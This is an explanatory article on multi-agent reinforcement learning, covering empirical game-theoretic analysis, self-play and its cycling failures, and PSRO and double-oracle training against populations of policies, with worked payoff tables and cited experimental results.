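# Training agents against populations of policies, and the limits of empirical game-theoretic evaluation

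## What are a policy, a population and an empirical game?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The program learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The rule is now usually a neural network. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, share one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. A poker policy that wins money from a timid opponent may lose money to a bold one, so nobody can score the policy without specifying its opponents.

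For this reason, researchers often train an agent against many opponents or partners instead of one. The policies they train or test the agent against form a population. Afterwards, they may play the policies against each other, enter the average payoffs in a table, and study the table using game theory. The table is called a payoff matrix, and the small game it defines is called an empirical game. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses "population-based training" to mean training against many policies, while other researchers use the phrase for a method of tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) across learners that run in parallel.

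### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In a normal-form game, all players choose an option at the same time, and the combination of choices determines each player's payoff. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the table shows the payoffs for the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
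| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player gets the same numbers with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not sum to zero, so both players may gain or lose together.

A player who always chooses rock follows a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each option, and its payoff is the average payoff weighted by those probabilities. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against this mixture, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 0.25 and scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent.

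A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third. Every strategy earns 0 on average against that mixture.

Away from equilibrium, at least one player could do better. Regret measures by how much. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $\sigma$ for the strategies everyone is using, and $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. Then

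$$\text{regret}_i(\sigma) = \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

If both players use the rock-heavy mixture above, each earns 0 and could earn 0.25 by switching to paper, so each has a regret of 0.25. Exploitability is the sum of the regrets, here 0.5, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Papers use different conventions, so anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check the definitions first. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" only for two-player games. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of the field, defines the regret of a combination of strategies as the largest regret of any one player, which would be 0.25 here.

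An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use, two players who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −3 each. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −5. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both defect and get −3.

Low regret can also be misleading. Albrecht and colleagues construct a game with a single equilibrium, worth 100 to each player, and another outcome worth 1 to each. The first player cannot gain by switching alone from the poorer outcome, and the second can gain only 1. Regret is therefore tiny, although each player receives 99 less than at the equilibrium.

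### A game estimated from simulations

Nobody can write down a payoff matrix with a row for every possible way of playing StarCraft, or of bidding in a long series of auctions. What researchers can often do is simulate such a situation. They choose a few policies, run the simulator many times for each combination, and record the average payoffs. A policy that makes thousands of decisions in the course of a match becomes a single strategy in the resulting game, one row of the matrix. If $r_i^{(k)}(s)$ is what player $i$ earned in run $k$ of the combination $s$, the estimated payoff after $m$ runs is

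$$\hat{u}_i(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} r_i^{(k)}(s).$$

All the definitions above also apply to the empirical game. A mixed strategy in this game is a probability distribution over whole policies, which multi-agent researchers call a meta-strategy.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three bidders who compete for three goods, sold one after the other. The highest bidder wins each good and pays the bid. The strategies are deliberately simple: work out how much the next good would add to the value of what you already hold, assume you will win nothing afterwards, and bid a fixed fraction of that amount. Bidders may use a fraction of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Three bidders with three options make 27 combinations, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten are distinct. From 10,000 simulations the survey obtains these average payoffs for one bidder, given what the other two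 do:

| Own fraction | Others: 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 51.5 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| **0.5** | 44.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| **0.7** | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 0.7 earns less than either alternative in every column, so a sensible bidder drops it. Once the other bidders drop it too, only the first, second and fourth columns remain, and in those 0.3 always earns more than 0.5. All three bidders therefore choose 0.3, which is the only equilibrium in pure strategies.

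The survey lists three ways in which an empirical game differs from the situation it is meant to describe, such as a real auction.

The simulator is itself a model. In the auction, it draws bidders' valuations from a distribution the researchers assumed, and real bidders may value the goods differently.

The matrix also covers only some of the possible policies. None of the three bidders looks ahead to the later auctions, and none bids below 0.3. When Wellman and colleagues simulated a bidder at 0.4 against two at 0.3, it earned about 50.5, which is less than 51.5, so the equilibrium still holds with that policy added. A bidder at 0.2 might earn more than 51.5, but we can't tell from this matrix. Empirical games can also leave out structure. Most are in normal form even when the real interaction unfolds move by move, and *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical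 Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) is part of an effort to estimate game trees instead.

Finally, the payoffs are noisy averages. 0.3 beats 0.5 in all three remaining columns, but in one of them only by 36.9 to 36.8. Cassell and Wellman point out that anyone who solves an empirical game also has to account for sampling error.

More simulation shrinks only the noise. With a million runs per combination, the table would still have no row for a bidder at 0.2.

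### From hand-written bidders to trained networks

The survey traces the idea of a game over a restricted set of strategies to a 2000 paper by Armantier and colleagues. The earliest explicit example found for the survey is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Walsh studied how a supply chain forms when firms bid in an auction for the right to take part. He simulated bidding strategies from one parametric family and looked for approximate equilibria among them. In 2002, Walsh and a group at IBM applied the method to pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. Their paper was the first to argue openly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation.

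The name came a few years later, when *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) presented the approach as a bridge between simulation and game theory. Much of the early work studied the Trading Agent Competition, in which research teams entered their own trading programs in simulated markets. Because the teams worked independently, researchers had to work out afterwards how the programs affected one another. For instance, an empirical game of the 2003 supply-chain tournament helped explain its bouts of ruinous price cutting.

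In most of these studies, people designed the strategies, sometimes using an automatic search to set a parameter or two. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues linked empirical games to deep reinforcement learning by introducing policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly trains a new neural network against a mixture of the existing policies and adds it to the matrix. A learning algorithm could then supply the policies, but the matrix still contains only those that a person or a training run happened to produce.

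The method has since spread beyond auctions and board games. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) samples a set of strategies, simulates them in pairs from varied starting states, and treats the average payoffs as a game in which to study collusion. In *Game of Phones* (2026), the players are language models, some acting as phone scammers and others as baiters. Each entry of the payoff matrix is the scammer's average payoff when one scamming strategy plays against one baiting strategy. The game's value at equilibrium measures which side has the advantage, and a value near zero means the sides are evenly matched.

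### Three meanings of "best"

Once the matrix is filled in, the "best" policy in it can mean at least three things. A policy may dominate another, earning more than the other does against every opponent considered. It may beat every rival head to head. Or it may have the highest average score. The invented table below shows why it is important to distinguish these. Payoffs are again 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, averaged over many games, so 0.1 means winning about 55 percent of the time and 0.9 about 95 percent.

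| | vs Steady | vs Crusher | vs Novice | Average over the two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| **Crusher** | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| **Novice** | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.55 |

Steady beats both rivals, but Crusher has a much higher average, entirely because it beats Novice by a large margin. Neither dominates the other, because Steady does better against Steady and Crusher, while Crusher does better against Novice. Both dominate Novice, which does worse than either of them in every column.

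Voting theorists have long known that the last two readings can conflict. A Condorcet winner is an option that wins every pairwise contest, whereas the Borda method gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking and adds them up. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) works through an election in which the two methods pick different options. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI agents by treating each task as a voter. In its example, three agents compete in five sports. Agent C finishes ahead of A in most of the sports and ahead of B in most of them, so C is the Condorcet winner, but A and C tie under both Borda scoring and Elo, the rating system from chess.

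Sometimes no policy beats all the others. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic in this way, since every option loses to another and each has an average payoff of zero. In a transitive game, you can predict which of two policies wins from a single skill rating for each.

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, dominance is the strongest of the three claims. A policy that dominates all the others must also have the highest average and win every pairing. It must beat Novice, for example, because it earns more against Novice than Novice earns against a copy of itself, which is 0. The same argument applies to every other rival. The reverse does not hold, as Steady and Crusher both show.

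In general-sum games, a player with a dominant strategy can still earn less than its opponents. In the auction without the 0.7 bidder, bidding 0.3 dominates bidding 0.5. Yet when one 0.3 bidder plays against two 0.5 bidders, it earns 36.9 and they earn 40.9 each. Switching to 0.5 would still lower its earnings, because three 0.5 bidders earn only 36.8 each. Dominance compares what one player would earn from two different choices, while a head-to-head result compares what two players earn in the same match.

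The dominance also holds only because the game leaves out the 0.7 bidder. Against two opponents who bid 0.7, bidding 0.5 earns 29.9, while bidding 0.3 earns 28.0.

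## Why is one training opponent not enough?

A policy in training needs something to play against, and the simplest choice is one fixed opponent. The policy then learns whatever beats that opponent, including tricks that work against no other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow the result can be in Core War, a game in which small programs share one computer memory and try to crash each other. For each of 294 human-written programs, a language model wrote and repeatedly modified a rival meant to beat it. Together, the rivals beat or tied 96.3 percent of the human programs, but a single rival beat or tied only 27.9 percent on average.

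Self-play replaces the fixed opponent with the learner itself. The policy plays against itself or a recent copy, improves, and then faces the improved version. The opponent stays about as strong as the learner, and nobody has to build it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, traces self-play from the backgammon program TD-Gammon to AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi, and explains why stable self-play is hard.

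### When beating yourself means getting better

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, set out what self-play takes for granted. Write $\phi(v,w)$ for the score of policy $v$ against policy $w$, positive if $v$ wins on average. In a symmetric zero-sum game, $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. They call the game transitive if every policy has a rating $f$ such that

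$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

This is a strict form of the idea, because the ratings must determine the margin of victory as well as the winner. If each new version of a policy beats the one before, the ratings rise with each version. The newest version therefore beats all the earlier ones, even though it trained only against its predecessor.

In such a game, anything that raises $f$ raises the score against every opponent equally, but a learner can hardly detect its improvement from wins against a fixed opponent once it is much stronger. Under the Elo system, a player who gains 10 rating points wins about 1.4 percentage points more often against an equal. Against someone 800 points weaker, the same gain adds only about 0.05 percentage points, because the player already wins 99 percent of the time. Self-play avoids this by keeping the opponent's strength close to the learner's.

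Chess and Go are close enough to transitive that self-play has worked extremely well in both, although opponents trained to beat self-play Go programs later found weaknesses in them.

### Going round in circles

Most games are neither purely transitive nor purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The construction is short. Let $f(v)$ be the average score of $v$ against all policies, and let $c$ be whatever the ratings fail to explain:

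$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v,w).$$

Averaging both sides over all opponents $w$ gives $f(v)$ on the left, by definition. The bracket also averages to $f(v)$, because the ratings average to zero in a zero-sum game. So $c$ must average to zero for every policy, which means that whatever a policy gains against some opponents, it loses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game with this property cyclic.

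The invented match between Steady, Crusher and Novice shows how a cycle can go unnoticed. Their ratings, averaged over all three policies, including a copy of the policy being rated, are 0.10 for Steady, 0.27 for Crusher and −0.37 for Novice.

| Pairing | Score | Difference in ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady against Crusher** | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.27 |
| **Crusher against Novice** | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
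| **Novice against Steady** | −0.20 | −0.47 | 0.27 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 0.27 instead of 1. You would not guess this from the results alone, since Steady beats both its rivals. The split also depends on which policies are averaged and how they are weighted.

For a game with no transitive part at all, Balduzzi and colleagues offer the disc game. A policy is a point in a disc, here of radius 1, and $v = (v_1, v_2)$ scores

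$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

against $w$. Start self-play at $(1,0)$. Against this opponent, a policy scores $-v_2$, so the best response is $(0,-1)$, which wins by 1. The best response to $(0,-1)$ is $(-1,0)$, and the best response to that is $(0,1)$. Each again wins by 1. The best response to $(0,1)$ is $(1,0)$, where training began.

This run produces four convincing victories in a row, but the third new policy, $(0,1)$, ties with the first and loses by 1 to the starting point. All four policies have an average score of zero over the disc.

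The best policy is the centre, $(0,0)$, which ties with every other policy and so cannot be exploited. Every policy on the rim loses by 1 to its best response. A learner that takes small steps instead of jumping to the best response still moves away from the centre. Suppose each step covers a fraction $\eta$ of the learner's distance from the centre, in the direction that most improves its score against its current self. That direction is always at right angles to the line from the centre, so each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a policy that starts at a distance of 0.1 becomes more exploitable at every step as it circles the centre about seven times and reaches the rim after about 460 steps.

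Balduzzi and colleagues also compared training methods on two games with strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. Differentiable Lotto is a smooth variant in which players place servers to attract customers. With the same training budget, self-play did worst in both games, behind three methods that train against mixtures of earlier policies. Part of the gap arose because the comparison used only the final policy from self-play but a whole population from each of the other methods. When the researchers kept every policy that self-play had produced, it still came last in Lotto, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the three other methods because some of its earlier policies were still useful.

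### Learning one partner's habits

A policy can also fail without any cycle, by overfitting to the opponent or partner it trained with. Lanctot and colleagues devised a test for this in their 2017 paper on PSRO. They trained two agents together, each learning separately and treating the other as part of the environment. They repeated the run several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another.

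The scores form a square matrix. Its diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and the other entries hold pairs of strangers. Each entry is the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes. If $\bar{D}$ is the mean of the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ the mean of everything else, the proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

Lanctot and colleagues call the matrix a joint-policy correlation matrix. A loss of zero means that strangers do as well together as training partners.

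Their main game was laser tag on a grid. An agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and scores a point for hitting the other agent twice. The agent that was hit reappears elsewhere but loses no points, so both can score well in the same episode. Agents were tested with the partner they had trained with and with agents from separate runs that used the same algorithm, map and settings. On the smallest map, they scored 30.44 with their training partners and 20.03 with agents from other runs, a loss of 34.2 percent. On the largest map, the scores were 20.15 and 5.71, a loss of 71.7 percent.

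Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents against a hierarchy of policies, in which each level learns to respond to a mixture of the levels below it. With ten levels, the loss shrank sharply:

| Laser tag map | Trained with one partner | Trained against a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Smallest** | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| **Middle** | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| **Largest** | 71.7% | 15.0% |

On the smallest map, the hierarchy made agents slightly worse with their own training partners (28.20 instead of 30.44) but much better with partners they had not trained with (26.63 instead of 20.03). Most of the benefit on the largest map came from the first three levels, which cut the loss to 24.6 percent. Five levels cut it to 15.6 percent.

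In two other games, the loss was very small. Agents that had not trained together scored 0.3 percent lower than those that had when the task was gathering apples. They scored 2.2 percent lower when each had to find its way to a destination, with a point for both once both arrived. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these tasks need no coordination, so neither agent has much reason to learn the other's habits. In laser tag, where to aim and where to hide depend on what the other agent does.

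The measure adds up both players' points, so in competitive games it shows that strangers score less in total, but not whether one of them played badly or one defended well.

### Self-play with newer methods

These experiments are from 2017 and 2019, and learning algorithms have changed since. For years, researchers assumed that self-play with an ordinary algorithm would fail in games with hidden information, where cycles are common. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, put that assumption to the test. They argue that a policy gradient method, which shifts probability towards actions that paid off, can avoid cycling if it does two more things: keep the policy somewhat random and limit the size of each update. Magnetic mirror descent, one such method, has a separate term for each:

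$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

The first term is the expected value of the chosen action. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the second term pulls the new policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, such as one that acts uniformly at random. The third term keeps the new policy near the current one.

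In the disc game, adding a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards the centre to the small steps described above makes the policy spiral inwards, as long as the step size $\eta$ is less than $2\alpha/(1+\alpha^2)$, which is roughly $2\alpha$ when the pull is weak. With larger steps, the policy still spirals outwards. The pull leads straight to the equilibrium in this game because the equilibrium is random play, at the centre. In most games random play is not an equilibrium, so the pull has to weaken as training goes on, and the steps have to shrink with it.

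Rudolph and colleagues ran seven algorithms on five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, the three ordinary policy gradient methods, all using self-play, did best. Neither PSRO nor a method that trains against the average of past policies outperformed them. This is strong evidence that self-play need not cycle, though it covers only five games, four of them similar, and training stopped at 10 million steps. The comparison also included only the original PSRO, not its many later variants.

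A policy can be exploitable even if its training doesn't cycle. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a modified algorithm and reports exploitability more than 15 percent lower than that of several policy gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent. The policies trained with those methods must therefore have had weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

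In larger games, nobody can compute exploitability, so the evidence comes from matches. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used self-play to train a program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. They started with strong regularization (the pull towards randomness) and large updates, then reduced both. The program beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and earned extra money for each win, so he had good reason to look for a weakness. The program also searches ahead during play, so the result isn't due to self-play alone.

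*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a simpler method for a real-time strategy game. The agent trained only against the current version of itself, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games on a public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent had fared worse. Its developers reported that self-play on wins and losses alone led to an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy.

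The newer agent still seems to benefit from its earlier versions. Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. From iteration 4,000 onwards, this averaged network beat the latest version at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points. They suspect that it retains answers to opponents the latest version no longer meets. This resembles the disc game, where the average of the four policies in the cycle is exactly the centre, but the comparison is only suggestive because averaging a neural network's parameters is not the same as averaging its behaviour.

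Cycles still appeared in a second Core War experiment, in which Kumar and colleagues evolved programs over many rounds. In some runs each new program had to beat only the last champion, and in others it had to beat the last ten. Using ten champions instead of one cut the number of rock-paper-scissors trios among the champions by 77 percent. But even the programs evolved against only the last champion got better over time against human-written programs they had not faced in training. A run can therefore cycle and improve at once, as you would expect in a game with both a transitive and a cyclic part.

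In that experiment the language model wrote the players, but other researchers train the model itself to play, using self-play, mainly to improve its general reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple poker game and a negotiation game. When a model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its gains on reasoning tests levelled off. The self-play model won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier, and its reasoning scores kept improving.

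Liu and colleagues take the steady win rate as a sign that the challenge increased as the model improved. But the win rate would look much the same if the model were not improving, or were slowly cycling through the same strategies. Their results against an outside opponent are more informative. Across six games, three of which were not used in training, the model trained on the other three had a 59.5 percent win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 18.7 percent before training.

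The latest work varies the games more than the opponents. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write 26 new zero-sum games and checked that the code matched the rules. They first trained a model on games that a larger model had played against itself, which raised the smaller model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play against a copy of the current model added another 2.4 points. A model could improve on all 13 benchmarks and still lose to an opponent that plays differently from itself.

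## How does an agent train against a mixture of earlier policies?

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies because the learner trains only against its latest opponent and forgets how to beat the others. One remedy is to keep every policy trained so far and train the next one against a mixture of them. The rule that sets how often each old policy appears in the mixture is called a meta-strategy solver, and most such rules use the payoff matrix.

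Most of the methods in this section build on double oracle, an algorithm that McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003 in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. They wanted to plan a robot's path while an adversary places sensors in its way. They modeled this as a zero-sum matrix game, with a row for each plan the robot could follow and a column for each cost function the adversary could choose. The full matrix may be enormous, but finding the best plan for a known cost function is easy. Double oracle therefore starts with only a few rows and columns. It finds an equilibrium of this small game, finds each player's best response to it in the full game, adds those responses to the matrix, and solves again. An "oracle" is any procedure that returns a best response.

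### From double oracle to PSRO

In StarCraft or poker, no quick calculation returns a best response. PSRO trains one by reinforcement learning instead:

1. Start with one policy for each player, usually one that acts at random.
2. Simulate matches between the policies and enter the average payoffs in the matrix.
3. Run the meta-strategy solver on the matrix to get a probability for each policy.
4. Train a new policy for each player. In every training episode, draw the opponent's policy from the meta-strategy and leave it unchanged.
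5. Add the new policies to the population and go back to step 2, simulating only the combinations that are still missing.

Since the opponents don't learn during step 4, the learner can treat them as part of its environment, and any single-agent learning algorithm can be used. In a symmetric game, both players can share one population.

The simulations in step 2 take a lot of computation when there are many players. With ten policies per player, there are 100 combinations for two players and 10,000 for four. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) is an attempt to avoid these simulations.

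The hierarchy that reduced overfitting in laser tag is a parallel version of PSRO. Lanctot and colleagues fixed the number of levels in advance and trained all of them at once, each against slightly outdated copies of the others. The hierarchy doesn't need a stored matrix because each level adjusts its mixture as results come in.

Both versions end with a mixture of policies, and performance can depend on whether you play the whole mixture or only the newest policy. Playing only the newest policy raised the loss with unfamiliar policies from 5.5 to 14.7 percent on the smallest laser tag map, but lowered it from 15.0 to 11.8 percent on the largest.

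### The solver decides what the next policy learns

Several older algorithms are special cases of this loop that differ only in the solver:

| Solver | The next policy trains against | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Newest policy only** | The latest addition | Self-play |
| **Uniform** | Every policy equally often | Fictitious play |
| **Nash equilibrium** | An equilibrium of the current matrix | Double oracle |

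"Self-play" here means responding to the last finished policy, which Lanctot and colleagues call iterated best response.

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) includes a small example that shows how much the solver can matter. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, and the table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
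|---|---|---|---|
| **$a_1$** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **$a_2$** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **$a_3$** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose $a_2$, which beats the other two strategies. Suppose training starts with $a_1$ alone and the oracle is exact. The next table shows each strategy's payoff against the training mixture in each round. The algorithm adds the strategy with the highest payoff.

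| Solver and round | Mixture of $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | $a_1$ earns | $a_2$ earns | $a_3$ earns | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash, round 1** | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | $a_3$ |
| **Nash, round 2** | 0, 0, 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | $a_2$ |
| **Nash, round 3** | 0, 1, 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −2 | $a_2$, so it stops |
| **Uniform, round 1** | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | $a_3$ |
| **Uniform, round 2** | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | −1.5 | 1.05 | 1.5 | $a_3$ again |
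| **Uniform, round 3** | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | −2 | 1.37 | 1 | $a_2$ |

The two runs first differ in round 2. Against both $a_1$ and $a_3$, $a_3$ earns more than $a_1$, so the Nash solver puts all its weight on $a_3$, and the next response is $a_2$. The uniform solver still gives $a_1$ half the weight. Against that mixture, $a_3$ earns $\tfrac12(3) + \tfrac12(0) = 1.5$, while $a_2$ earns $\tfrac12(0.1) + \tfrac12(2) = 1.05$, so training produces $a_3$ again. The second copy raises the weight of $a_3$ to two thirds. In round 3, $a_2$ therefore earns $\tfrac13(0.1) + \tfrac23(2) \approx 1.37$, while $a_3$ earns 1, and training produces $a_2$.

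The uniform solver finds $a_2$ only because it counts the copy. If it ignored duplicates, the mixture would stay at half and half, the response would always be $a_3$, and $a_2$ would never enter the population.

Even after that, the uniform mixture improves slowly, as each later round adds another copy of $a_2$. With $k$ copies, the mixture loses $4.1/(3+k)$ to its best response, so it takes 38 copies to bring each player's regret down to 0.1. The population is as good as double oracle's once $a_2$ enters, so any comparison of the two depends on which mixture you evaluate.

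Self-play does as well as double oracle in this game because the newest policy happens to be the equilibrium of the matrix each time. It does worse in the disc game because it keeps cycling through the same four policies. Double oracle can also collect those four policies, but it then solves their matrix. Every equilibrium of that matrix averages to the centre of the disc, which is unexploitable, so the algorithm stops. It may stop a round earlier if the solver chooses an equal mixture of two opposite policies.

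### Keeping every policy in the mixture

Lanctot and colleagues saw a drawback in both fictitious play and double oracle. Fictitious play does not account for how good the old policies are. Double oracle trains only against policies that appear in the current equilibrium, so its responses may play poorly against other policies. In the game above, $a_2$ trains only against $a_3$ and later earns 0.1 against $a_1$, where $a_3$ would earn 3.

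Their compromise, projected replicator dynamics, borrows a model of natural selection. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' meta-strategies and $A$ the first player's payoff matrix. The probability of policy $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\big[(Ay)_k - x^{\top}Ay\big].$$

The bracket is policy $k$'s payoff minus the mixture's average payoff, so policies that do better than average become more common. The solver takes many small steps in this direction. Whenever a probability falls below $\gamma/n$, where $n$ is the number of policies, the solver moves to the nearest mixture in which every policy has probability at least $\gamma/n$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ forces the uniform mixture, while $\gamma = 0$ lets a policy's probability shrink to zero.

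In the earlier population of $a_1$ and $a_3$, both players start by choosing each policy with probability 0.5. Policy $a_1$ earns −1.5 and the mixture earns 0, so the probability of $a_1$ falls at a rate of 0.75. A step of size 0.1 takes it from 0.5 to 0.425. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it keeps falling until it reaches the minimum of 0.2. Against 20 percent $a_1$ and 80 percent $a_3$, $a_2$ earns 1.62 and $a_3$ earns 0.6, so the next policy is $a_2$, as in double oracle. However, a fifth of its training is against $a_1$. If the minimum were above about 0.41, $a_3$ would be the best response again and the run would start like fictitious play.

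### What the loop guarantees

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game if its responses are exact. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) give the argument in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. If both players' best responses to the current mixture are already in the matrix, neither can improve on it, because the mixture is an equilibrium of that matrix. The mixture is then an equilibrium of the full game too. Otherwise, at least one player adds a new strategy. There are finitely many strategies, so the process must end.

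Double oracle can take a very long time, though. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium uses all three strategies, so the algorithm has to add every strategy in the game. Zhang and Sandholm show that the same can happen even when the equilibrium is a single strategy. In their bigger-number game, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the largest number. But if both start at 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number would win only 1. The best response to 1 is then 2, and the players keep moving up one number at a time. If the players write their numbers as 20 binary digits, without seeing each other's, the game is easy to describe, but double oracle needs more than a million rounds to solve it.

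Double oracle can get close to an equilibrium long before it finds an exact one. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player writes a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium requires all $2^k$ strings, but after $2t$ rounds a player could gain only on the order of $1/t$ by changing strategy. They also note that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in very large games.

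A cleverer solver can't remove the worst case if it uses only the payoffs among the policies already in the population, as all the solvers described so far do. For any such solver and any number $N$, *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never finds an equilibrium or finds one only after adding every strategy. The uniform solver that ignores duplicates is an example of the first failure. Some of these games aren't hard in themselves, since a solver with access to payoffs outside the population would finish within a few rounds.

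The guarantee also depends on the solver being a Nash solver. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, studied α-Rank, which scores policies by a random walk that mostly moves towards whatever does better against the current policy. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, its result is unique and easy to compute for many players. They give a game in which it fails. With numbers filled in for their symbols, the row player's payoffs are:

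| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats every other policy by a little, and playing X is the only equilibrium. Starting from C, PSRO with α-Rank adds D, then A, then B. α-Rank then gives A and B a weight of one third each and C and D one sixth each. Against this mixture C scores about 31, mostly from B, while X scores 0.1. The best response is C, which is already in the population, so the run ends without adding X. Double oracle makes the same first three additions but then adds X, because it responds to an equilibrium of the four-policy matrix. None of the four policies scores more than 0 against that equilibrium, so X is the best response with 0.1.

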